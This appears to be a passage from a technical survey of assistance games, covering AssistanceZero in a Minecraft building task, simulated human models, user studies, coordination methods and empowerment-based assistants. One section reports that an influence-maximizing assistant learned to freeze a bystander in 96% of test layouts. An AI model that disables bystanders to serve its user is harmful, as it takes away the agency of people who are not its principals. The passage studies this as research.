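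The same shortcut would fail for the human's part, because she chooses her action knowing the blueprint. Suppose the assistant believes that a cell should be air with probability 0.8 and stone with probability 0.2, and the simulated human places stone there. Under the old belief, she would lose 0.6 on average. The new belief takes into account that she placed the block, which means it is probably right. If the search used the old belief, it would assign expected losses to most of the human's surprising moves, which are the moves that teach the assistant the most.

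### Training

AssistanceZero alternates between playing and learning. It plays 256 games in parallel, each with a house drawn from the training set, and chooses every assistant action by tree search. After 64 steps, it pauses the games, trains the network on recent data and then continues the games with the improved network. The training minimizes a sum of five terms, averaged over the steps in the data:

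$$\begin{aligned} &\lambda_1 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{\mathrm{MCTS}}_t \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)\big) + \lambda_2 \big(\hat{V}(h_t) - G_t\big)^2 - \lambda_3 \log \hat{p}(\theta \mid h_t) \\ &+ \lambda_4 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat{p}(\theta \mid h_t) \,\|\, \hat{p}_t(\theta)\big) - \lambda_5 \log \hat{p}(a^H_t \mid h_t) \end{aligned}$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $G_t$ is the discounted reward the team earned from step $t$ on.

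| Term | Effect | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| First | Moves the policy head towards the action probabilities that the search produced | 1 |
| Second | Moves the value head towards the reward that followed | 0.01 |
| Third | Raises the probability that the goal head gives to the true blueprint | 3 |
| Fourth | Keeps the goal head close to the predictions it made during play | rises from 0 to 30 |
| Fifth | Raises the probability that the human-action head gives to the human's actual action | 1 |

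The first two terms come from AlphaZero. They let the network and the search improve each other, because the search produces better actions than the policy head alone and the policy head then learns to propose those actions.

The third and fifth terms are ordinary supervised learning. The trainer knows the blueprint in every simulated game and uses it as the correct answer, although the network never receives it as input. At every step, the goal head gets a correct answer for every cell, while PPO gets a single number that mixes the effects of many actions. With real users, the blueprint would have to come from somewhere else. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* presents a public demonstration, based on AssistanceZero, that retrains the assistant on recordings of players' completed building sessions. The finished house could serve as the correct answer, but the announcement includes no measurements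 of how well this works.

Laidlaw and colleagues added the fourth term because the goal head tended to memorize the most recent houses. This is understandable because a full game takes about 23 rounds of 64 steps and the stored data cover only the last 16 rounds, so the network trains repeatedly on the same few hundred houses. The fourth term limits the memorizing by keeping the network's predictions close to those it made during play, before it had trained on that part of the game.

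Training took 500 rounds, or about 8.2 million steps. At 100 simulations per assistant action, that is roughly 820 million simulations, nearly all of which run the network once. To make this feasible, Laidlaw and colleagues wrote their own simulator of the game, which runs about 100 times as fast as Minecraft.

### Results with the imitation-based human

Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant in 1,000 games with houses it had not seen in training. The human was the same imitation-based model as in training. A negative or zero share in the last column means the assistant gave no net help. Human actions include only placing and breaking blocks.

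| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| The same, rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| The same, with the block-type signal | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

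AssistanceZero built almost four times as much of the house as the best PPO assistant and saved the human 42 actions, about a fifth of the human's work. The reported margins of error are at most 1.5 percentage points for the shares of the house built and three actions for the human's action counts, so chance in the test games can't explain the difference.

The human built about 53% of the house with AssistanceZero's help, compared with 71% when working alone. The assistant built another 27 percentage points, of which 18 replaced work she would otherwise have done and nine were additional progress. She needed about three actions per percentage point in both cases, so she saved actions because she had less to build, not because she built more efficiently.

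In the test, the assistant performed the same, within the margins of error, whether it used search or simply followed the policy head. The search ran 20 simulations per action, about as many as a GeForce 1080 Ti graphics card can run in real time. The policy head had evidently learned what search could contribute, at least with so few simulations. This rules out the explanation that AssistanceZero beat PPO because it searched before each move. Because most of the planning happens in advance, the finished assistant also needs little computation, and a person doesn't have to wait while it plans. According to the instructions for the *Minecraft Building Assistance Game* code, a computer without a graphics processor can run the assistant if the number of simulations is set to one, which takes actions straight from the policy head.

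The comparison does not equalize training effort, though. The PPO assistants trained for 300 rounds of the same size, or 4.9 million steps, and ran no simulations in between. More training might not have helped a policy that had already converged to doing nothing, but the experiment doesn't show this.

Laidlaw and colleagues also removed two parts of AssistanceZero to see how much each contributes:

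| Version | House completed | Human actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.5% ± 3.2 | 154 ± 9 | 25.2% ± 4.6 |
| No memory layers | 69.0% ± 3.6 | 192 ± 11 | −0.6% ± 5.2 |
| No penalty for changing goal predictions | 76.8% ± 2.6 | 167 ± 10 | 18.1% ± 5.1 |

Without memory, the assistant became useless. Some loss is expected in a POMDP, but its size is surprising because even without memory, the network sees which player last changed each cell, and therefore much of what the human has built. PPO did slightly better without memory, probably because learning what to remember requires a clear training signal. The blueprint and the human's actions provide that signal in AssistanceZero, but the noisy reward in PPO does not. The evidence for the penalty on changing goal predictions is weaker, because the margins of error for the two shares overlap.

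Neither test removes search from training, so an assistant with the same four heads might do nearly as well if it learned its policy another way. The closest comparison is the PPO version that also predicted the blueprint, which built only 2.8% of the house. But it had no human-action head, and its policy still learned from the noisy reward.

### A best response to one human

AssistanceZero trains the assistant against a fixed human policy. The published code trains the human model first, then loads it to train the assistant. The result is an approximate best response to that model, not an optimal joint policy. This corresponds to one step of JESP, in which the assistant's policy improves while the human's stays fixed.

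The assistant is also only an approximate best response. A neural network replaces Bayes' rule, the goal head treats cells as independent, and the search tries only a small number of actions. The discount factor of 0.95 also gives the assistant little reason to do things that help only much later, such as leaving a choice open until the human has shown more of her plan. A reward 20 steps away counts for 36% of its value and one 100 steps away for 0.6%, in a game of up to 1,500 steps. No theorem bounds the loss from these approximations. Exact solvers can't handle a game of this size, so it is also unknown how much of the house a true best response would build.

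An optimal joint policy could do better still by changing how the human builds. In another video, the assistant digs out the inside of the foundation after watching the human mark its outline. A human who knew the assistant did this could begin every part of the house with an outline. Malik and colleagues' adapted POMCP lets the simulated human learn such habits, but it can't handle this many goals. In AssistanceZero, the simulated human doesn't learn, so she teaches the assistant on purpose only if the people in the recordings did.

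## Human models and the test with real players

AssistanceZero learns an approximate best response to a simulated person, so how well it helps a real one depends on how alike the two are. Let $\hat\pi_H$ be the human model and $\pi_H$ the real person's policy, with best responses $\hat\pi_R$ and $\pi_R^*$. Suppose that, whatever the assistant does, replacing the person with the model changes the team's expected return by at most $\varepsilon$. Then

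$$J(\pi_H, \hat\pi_R) \;\geq\; J(\hat\pi_H, \hat\pi_R) - \varepsilon \;\geq\; J(\hat\pi_H, \pi_R^*) - \varepsilon \;\geq\; J(\pi_H, \pi_R^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

The middle step holds because $\hat\pi_R$ is the best response to the model. The team therefore loses at most $2\varepsilon$ from training with the model. But in a long game, $\varepsilon$ can be large even if the model is nearly right at every step. If the model and the person choose differently only once in 1,000 steps on average, a game of 1,500 steps has a 78% chance of at least one difference, after which the two games can diverge.

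A wrong human model also leads the assistant to wrong conclusions about the goal. Suppose an assistant is 99% sure that a roof should be wood rather than stone, and the person places one stone block by mistake. If the human model's rate of such mistakes is one in 10,000 blocks, Bayes' rule lowers the belief in wood to 1%, and the assistant may start tearing down a correct roof. If the rate is one in 20, the belief falls only to 84%. AssistanceZero does not apply Bayes' rule explicitly, but its goal head learns to make similar inferences from games with the human model.

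### Eight models of a builder

Laidlaw and colleagues built eight human models for the Minecraft game. Two learned from reward alone, without human data, by building houses with the blueprint in view and no assistant. One used PPO with a bonus for random behaviour, which makes it resemble the Boltzmann model, and the other used AlphaZero.

Three more models learned by behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on recorded play. Given the situation and the blueprint, the network predicts the person's next action. The recordings cover 18 games by five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. They built alone in nine games. In the other nine, an experienced player helped them without seeing the blueprint, and the two could communicate only through their actions in the game. One model learned from the solo games, one from the assisted games and one from all 18.

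Eighteen games are very little data for a neural network, so Laidlaw and colleagues swapped block types at random during training. A stone house with a wooden roof could then also serve as an example of a wooden house with a stone roof. They also used heavy dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to prevent memorization. The network has memory and receives the person's previous action as an input, so it can infer the person's habits and skill level from the game so far. In the formal definition, the human's policy depends only on the state and the goal, but including this history made the predictions more accurate.

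The last three models each combine one of the imitators with a tree search, using a method called piKL. The table shows how well all eight models predict real players and how fast they build alone. Cross entropy is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the action the person took, so lower is better. For the six models based on recordings, the test games were left out of training.

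| Human model | Cross entropy, person alone | Cross entropy, person with assistant | House complete after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation, solo games | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 58% |
| Imitation, assisted games | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 71% |
| Imitation, all games | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL, solo games | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 82% |
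| piKL, assisted games | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 92% |
| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 42% | 95% |

With natural logarithms, a cross entropy of 1.89 means that the best imitator typically gave the person's action a probability of about 15%. The PPO model typically gave it about 1 in 200,000. Picking at random among the game's roughly 12,000 actions would give it about 1 in 12,000, a cross entropy of 9.4, so the PPO model predicts people worse than random guessing. A likely reason is that people can place the blocks of a house in many equally good orders, while the PPO model has learned one order and gives the others almost no probability.

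The imitation models have the opposite weakness, predicting single actions well but building far too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the slowness to compounding errors, in which a small mistake leads to a situation that is rare in the recordings, making the next mistake more likely.

### How piKL combines imitation with search

Chess programs that imitate people have a similar problem. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, point out that Maia, a network trained to predict human moves, plays well below the level of the strong players it imitates. Their remedy is a Monte Carlo tree search that uses the imitator as its guide. The search scores actions as AssistanceZero does, but with the imitator's probability $\tau(a)$ for each action $a$ in place of the policy head's. The shares of the visits form a policy $\pi$.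 Jacob and colleagues build on a 2020 result by Grill and colleagues that this policy approximately maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, Q(a) \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$$

The first term is the expected reward, and the second penalizes moving away from the imitator. The weight $\lambda$ is roughly $c/\sqrt{N}$, where $c$ is the constant in the score and $N$ is the number of simulations, so a larger $c$ keeps the model closer to recorded behaviour.

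For example, suppose the imitator gives action A a probability of 80% and action B 20%, and that A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. With $\lambda = 10$, piKL stays close to the imitator and chooses B 22% of the time. It chooses B 45% of the time with $\lambda = 1$ and 92% of the time with $\lambda = 0.1$.

In chess, a moderate amount of search made Maia both stronger and more human-like. Without search, Maia correctly predicted 53.2% of moves by players rated around 1900. With 50 simulations per move, its accuracy rose to 54.3% at $c = 2$ but fell to 52.4% at $c = 0.5$, where the search relied too heavily on its own value estimates.

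In the building game, Laidlaw and colleagues tried three values of $c$ with the imitator trained on all games. After five minutes, the model had finished 60% of the house at $c = 10$, 44% at $c = 30$, and 36% at $c = 50$. People had finished 42%, so Laidlaw and colleagues chose $c = 30$, which means the close match in pace is partly a result of tuning.

Search made the predictions worse here, although it had improved them in chess. Cross entropy rose from 1.89 to 1.98 for people building alone and from 1.99 to 2.20 for people with an assistant. The larger increase with an assistant may come from the search's simplifying assumption that the other player will do nothing. A real person who sees the assistant working on the roof can leave the roof to it. The search takes into account the blocks that the assistant has already placed, but it plans for the simulated person to place all the remaining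 ones.

### Which models produce useful assistants

Laidlaw and colleagues used AssistanceZero to train one assistant with each human model, then paired every assistant with all eight models for 100 games per pair. The table averages the results over the six models based on recordings, because the two reward-trained models behave so unlike people.

| Human model in training | Human actions | House completed |
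|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 217 | 78% |
| PPO | 208 | 79% |
| AlphaZero | 199 | 76% |
| Imitation, solo games | 187 | 81% |
| Imitation, assisted games | 178 | 80% |
| Imitation, all games | 184 | 83% |
| piKL, solo games | 179 | 83% |
| piKL, assisted games | 170 | 82% |
| piKL, all games | 172 | 83% |

The assistant trained with the PPO model saves its partners about nine actions, and those trained with piKL models save between 38 and 47. The algorithm is the same in every row, so the difference comes from the human model. For instance, the piKL model trained on all games takes 250 actions alone, 230 with the PPO-trained assistant and 183 with the assistant trained with that piKL model.

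Conversely, an assistant that has learned to help a human-like builder evidently hinders one that follows a different order. The PPO model needs 389 actions alone but 450 with the assistant trained on piKL and all games.

Laidlaw and colleagues chose the piKL model trained on all games for their remaining experiments because it predicts people well, builds at their pace and produces an assistant that works with other models. However, all six human-like partners in this cross-test come from the same 18 recordings. The test therefore shows that the assistant can work with partners modelled by a different method, but it provides little evidence of how the assistant would work with people who build differently from the original five.

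### Comparison with fine-tuned assistants

Developers train most AI assistants without using assistance games. They first train a network to predict human-made text or code (pretraining), then train it further on examples of good assistance (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the assistant's responses and the assistant learns to produce the kind they prefer.

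Laidlaw and colleagues built counterparts of the first two stages. For pretraining, they generated 10,000 games with the imitator that had been trained on all games, then trained a new network to predict its actions without seeing the blueprint. Like autocomplete, the resulting network acts when it is confident about what the person would do next. For fine-tuning, they trained the network to copy the experienced player who had helped in the nine assisted games. They tried 540 combinations of training settings to find the best version. They tested all the assistants with the chosen piKL model.

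| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero had an advantage in this test because it had trained with the same human model that the test used. That advantage cannot explain the whole gap, because assistants trained with other piKL models also saved this simulated person about 60 actions. The amount of data matters more for interpreting the result. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine games of expert help to copy, while commercial assistants learn from far more examples. AssistanceZero trained for millions of steps with a simulated person built from the same small set of recordings. The comparison shows the value of that training when demonstrations are scarce, but not how well fine-tuning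 would work with plenty of them.

Laidlaw and colleagues left out a full RLHF baseline because they consider it hard to apply to the game. RLHF normally treats the assistant as the only agent and has raters compare single responses to the same history. In the building game, a single response would be one action, and more than half of the assistant's actions are movements. A rater would struggle to judge whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up. They add that, for language models, fine-tuning alone often comes close to RLHF. Raters could perhaps compare longer stretches of play, so the experiment does not show whether some version of RLHF would rival AssistanceZero.

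### Sixteen people build a house

In the study with real players, 16 participants each received a different house that none of the assistants had seen. The blueprint appeared in the game as a transparent overlay, visible only to the participant. Each participant built their house five times in a row, first for practice and then once under each of four conditions: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human.

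People get faster when they build the same house again, so the order of the conditions matters. Laidlaw and colleagues used a Latin square design, which places each condition first, second, third and last equally often. They did not tell participants which assistant they were playing with, or whether the assistants differed.

| Assistant | Helpfulness, from 1 to 5 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
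| Fine-tuned | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Expert human | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

With AssistanceZero, participants placed and broke significantly fewer blocks than they did alone (p < 0.05, one-sided test). They were impressed that the assistant learned from corrections, but described the fine-tuned assistant as no help at all.

The study supports the claim that an assistant trained only with a simulated person can help real people. This assistant's advantage over the fine-tuned assistant is clear even with 16 people, since the two confidence intervals are far apart. The evidence on actions is weaker, because a one-sided test at the 5% level is a lenient standard. The count of placed and broken blocks also leaves out any time participants spent watching the assistant or walking around it.

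The task suited the assistant in ways that everyday tasks may not. Each participant could see a complete plan that did not change and, after the practice round, had already built it at least once. Someone who designs a house while building it may change her mind, which makes the early blocks poor evidence of how the finished house will look. The human model never changes its plan in this way, so the assistant has had no chance to learn how to respond when a person does.

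The human model also does not change its habits to suit a particular assistant. It can reproduce how the five recorded people behaved with an expert helper, but real users may come to rely on AssistanceZero for some jobs and watch it closely on others. Over weeks of use, their behaviour could become less like the model's. A study in which each person builds with the assistant only once cannot measure this change.

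### Simulated and real users in other tasks

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested the role of the human model more directly in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They used reinforcement learning to train several copies of a small language model as chatbot assistants, and varied only the simulated user. As in an assistance game, the user knew the purpose of the conversation and the assistant had to infer it. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

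After training with the role-playing simulator, the assistant's score in conversations with that simulator rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people worked with pairs of assistants on writing tasks, they preferred this assistant to the untrained version in only 51% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained version in 58% of comparisons, and to the one trained with the role-playing simulator in 57%.

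Making the role-playing simulator larger did not significantly improve results on a benchmark of real users' requests, but making the fine-tuned simulator larger did. Similarly, the most capable builders in the building game, PPO and AlphaZero, were the worst training partners. Suh and colleagues also tested assistants with simulators they had not trained with. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator scored 72.9 with the fine-tuned simulator, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 82.5. This order matches the ranking by real people, which gives some support to cross-tests like those of Laidlaw and colleagues, at least when one of the test partners is realistic.

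*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 451 people with 31 role-playing simulators as customers in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start, showed little real uncertainty and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76 out of 100, while people compared with other people scored 93.

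The errors also affect some users more than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. An assistant trained with such simulators could therefore look good on average and still serve these groups badly.

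Other results are more encouraging. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) compared assistants that guide someone through tasks in a simulated environment. The comparisons came out much the same with simulated users as with real participants, though there were only three real participants. The simulated users have to follow the assistant's instructions, and a person doing that is probably easier to imitate than one pursuing her own plan. *MindZero* (2026) tested a household assistant with 12 students in a simulated apartment. The assistant sped them up on all four tasks, while the same language model without its special training slowed them down on two.

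Overcooked, a video game in which players share a kitchen, is a common test of cooperation with strangers. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), agents generally scored lower with 40 real players than with artificial partners, partly because the players' experience varied so much. A single human model is unlikely to cover that range, so one remedy is to train with many kinds of partner. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) does this for the card game Hanabi. It varies piKL's $\lambda$ to simulate players of different skill, then trains a best response to them.

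Training with varied partners may not be enough if the agent does not also adapt during play. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tested an agent that infers its partner's strategy and adjusts to it. In Overcooked games with 119 people, this agent scored significantly higher than a plain best response to a population of simulated partners, and participants trusted it more. AssistanceZero's memory lets it adapt in a similar way, but it can learn to recognize only the kinds of player that its human model imitates, and that model was trained on data from five people.

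## Other deep-learning approaches to assistance

AssistanceZero needs a realistic human model and a large supply of example goals. Both can be hard to obtain outside a building game, so researchers have also looked for ways to train assistants without them. One approach trains the simulated human alongside the assistant, which removes the need for recordings of people. Another has the assistant increase the human's influence over what happens, which does not require knowing her goal.

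### Training both players together

In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained both players from scratch. A "principal" stands in for the human and knows the goal, which the assistant has to infer. In most of their games, the players move around a 5 × 5 grid with ten objects of two kinds. They earn 1 for each object of the target kind they collect and lose 1 for each of the other kind. A game lasts ten steps, and the players can communicate only through their movements.

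Each player uses a neural network with memory to estimate the future reward of every action. After each batch of games, training moves these estimates towards the reward that followed plus the estimated value of the next step. Unlike in JESP, both policies change at the same time, and the resulting pair is not guaranteed to be optimal or even an equilibrium.

The table shows average scores in games the players had not seen in training. In the last column, each move by the principal lowers the team's score by 0.4.

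| Players | Free movement | Costly movement |
|---|---|---|
| Principal alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Principal and assistant without memory | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Principal and assistant | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Principal and assistant that knows the goal | 4.9 | 4.0 |

When movement is penalized, the principal leaves most of the work to the assistant, which earns 3.2 of the 3.6 points. In one example, the assistant infers the goal from the fact that the principal does not move at all.

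The players can also learn to ask and answer questions. In another experiment, they see only neighbouring cells, and the assistant knows the goal in half the games. When it doesn't know the goal, it asks by walking into the principal's view. The principal answers by going to look at the object and taking one more step towards it only if the assistant should collect it.

Ten people then took the principal's place, each with a different trained assistant. They scored 4.2 on average with the assistant and 3.8 alone, a significant improvement, while the artificial pairs scored 4.6. Woodward and colleagues attributed this gap to the 12% of games in which the assistant collected the wrong kind of object. In the other games, people and assistants scored 4.7. These averages imply a score of very roughly 0.5 when the assistant misunderstood. If so, the assistant has to infer the goal correctly in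 about four out of five games for people to score higher with it than alone.

### Why strangers misread the signals

In the experiments with a restricted view, a trained pair tended to make its first move in the same direction every time, but the direction differed between training runs. Any direction works if both players have learned it, but each run settles on one by chance, and a partner from another run cannot predict which.

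*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating, and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Players who train together learn to pull the same one of the nine and earn 1. Players from different training runs choose the same lever one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. They would earn 0.9 if they both pulled the tenth lever, which each can identify because it is the only one with a different reward.

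Ordinary joint training, or self-play, looks for the policies with the highest $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. Other-Play instead maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\right]$$

where $\phi$ is a random relabelling of the states, actions and observations that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, $\phi$ shuffles the nine equal levers. Pulling a particular one of them is then worth 1/9, and pulling the tenth is worth 0.9. To train this way, the designer gives each player its own random relabelling in every game.

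Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players give one another hints about colour or rank and try to stack the cards of each of the five colours in order of rank. Self-play agents achieve very high scores by inventing codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a "blue" hint that tells the partner to play the first card from the left. In *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023), 30 training runs on a tiny version of Hanabi led to different conventions, and players with different conventions failed to coordinate.

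Other-Play shuffles the colours for one of the players at the start of each game, so a code based on a particular colour no longer works. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), the agents then tend to hint at a card's rank to show that the partner can play it. Ranks still work as signals because a 1 has to be played before a 2, whereas the colours are interchangeable. Hu and colleagues report that Other-Play agents scored higher than self-play agents when paired with independently trained partners and, in preliminary tests, with people.

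Other-Play removes only conventions that depend on interchangeable labels. In the cooking task from the section on best-response search, starting with meat means soup under one optimal plan and a sandwich under the other. The recipes use the ingredients differently, so no relabelling turns one plan into the other, and Other-Play gives no basis for choosing between them.

Other-Play can also discard conventions that people would find obvious. Suppose a person presses a blue or red button to request a blue or red object. If the designer treats the buttons as interchangeable, Other-Play shuffles them and the presses carry no information. If Other-Play instead swaps the colours of buttons and objects together, "blue means blue" and "blue means red" remain equally good. A person would use the matching colour, but that preference is not part of the rewards or the rules.

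Off-Belief Learning, which some of the same researchers introduced in 2021, trains each player to interpret its partner's past actions as if they came from a fixed policy, such as random play, while expecting the partner to play well from now on. Hints in Hanabi have to be true, so even a random hint of "blue" shows which cards are blue, but it cannot also mean "play your first card". The designer can then repeat the process with the learned policy in place of random play, which adds further meanings in a predictable order.

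However, random play is a poor starting point for an assistance game because the assistant can't infer anything about the human's goal from random actions. The fixed policy has to model a human who pursues her goal, like the solitary human from whom PPBR derives its signals.

Research on Hanabi also influenced AssistanceZero. Laidlaw and colleagues compare its goal predictions with learned belief search, a 2021 method that trains a network on simulated games to estimate hidden information, so that search does not need an exact belief.

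Work on coordination with strangers continues in Overcooked, for example in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) and *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), both described in the previous section. As in Hanabi, the players all know the goal, so good results show that an agent can adapt to how its partner plays, but not that it can infer what the partner wants.

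### Rewarding influence instead of progress

An assistant that makes no inference about the goal cannot misread a signal about it. Empowerment methods reward the assistant for increasing the human's influence on the future. They measure influence by the mutual information between her action $a^H$ and a later state $s^+$:

$$I(a^H; s^+ \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s)}\right]$$

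This quantity is high if knowing a person's action makes the later state much easier to predict. Suppose she is in a corridor and is equally likely to turn left or right. If both ways are open, her choice determines which room she reaches, and her influence is 1 bit. If boxes block both ways, she stays in the corridor whatever she tries, and her influence is zero. An assistant can increase her influence by moving the boxes, even if it doesn't know which room she wants.

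*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) used this idea to train assistants. It estimates influence by simulating random actions and measuring how widely the final states vary, which works poorly in large environments. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses neural networks instead. They learn to distinguish recorded states that followed a given situation from states that came from elsewhere. The networks produce one score that takes the human's action into account and one that ignores it. The difference between these scores approximates the logarithm in the formula, up to a constant, and serves as the assistant's reward in ordinary reinforcement learning.

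The two methods did equally well in a grid where the assistant moves two obstacles around a person. With more obstacles, the new method did better, while AvE did worse than an assistant that acted at random. Myers and colleagues also tested both in Overcooked with a simulated human who imitates recorded players:

| Kitchen layout | New method | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
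| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method beats random behaviour in all three kitchens. Its advantage over reward inference is less informative because that baseline does no better than random in the second kitchen and much worse than random in the third, so the experiment does not show that empowerment beats a good solution of the assistance game. The experiment also had no human participants.

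### When influence and benefit come apart

Myers and colleagues prove a link between influence and reward. If the human follows the Boltzmann model with parameter β, and the horizon is long enough, then

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \leq \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is her total discounted influence and $J$ her expected reward, averaged over possible goals. More influence thus guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward. But the proof assumes that every state is reachable and that the human's rewards are spread evenly over all the states. In the building game, this would make a random heap of blocks as likely a goal as a house.

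A real person has particular goals, and reaching them may reduce her options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who want a child. Parents have fewer choices of holiday destination, but an assistant should not discourage people from having children for that reason.

A subtler problem is that the measure counts the outcomes the person can bring about and gives no extra weight to those she wants. In the corridor, suppose the assistant has cleared only the way to the left. Turning left takes her to a room, and turning right leaves her in the corridor. These are different outcomes, so her influence over this one step is already 1 bit. Clearing the way to the right would not increase it, even if that is where she wants to go.

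Increasing one person's influence can also reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with movable boxes. They trained assistants either to increase the user's influence or to infer and serve her goal. The table shows the percentage of 100 random layouts in which the bystander had less influence with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

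| What the assistant can do | Increases the user's influence | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The definition counts a loss of any size, so an assistant with no consistent effect on the bystander could produce a rate near 50%. Most of the figures are therefore weak evidence of systematic harm, though the 96% rate is a clear exception. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal and freezes the bystander to prevent them. The other assistant has less reason to do this because its estimate of the user's influence already assumes that the bystander moves at random.

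In this comparison, goal inference protected the bystander less than empowerment did, and neither objective gives weight to the bystander. Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximized the sum of both people's influence. In 106 layouts where the original empowerment assistant had reduced the bystander's influence, the new objective raised it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user earned significantly less reward.

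A person's immediate success can also conflict with her long-term abilities. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu et al., 2026) studies a coach that shares the controls of a simulated racing drone with a learner. The learner wants to fly well now, while the coach's reward depends on how well she would fly without help. Wang and colleagues cite AssistanceZero as a scalable solver but argue that coaching is not an assistance game, because the coach and the learner have different rewards.

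The computation is nevertheless similar. Wang and colleagues simulate a learner whose hidden skill changes with her successes and failures, which turns the coach's problem into a POMDP. Once the human's policy is part of the environment, a solver needs only the assistant's reward, which the human need not share. In a study with 33 people, 40 minutes of training with the coach cut lap times by 27.9% on average, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other coaching methods.

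### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, adapted empowerment to language models that complete code. They reason that a programmer has little influence while typing predictable text, so the assistant should write that text and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

The assistant is trained on existing programs. At a random point in a program, a language model estimates the probability of the text that follows, and the assistant learns to write the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.5. The running products are 0.99, 0.96, 0.91 and 0.46, so with a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

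When a larger language model acted as the programmer, this training raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline. Ellis and colleagues then ran a study with 18 programmers, comparing the assistant with an untrained model limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion.

| | Trained assistant | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
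| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

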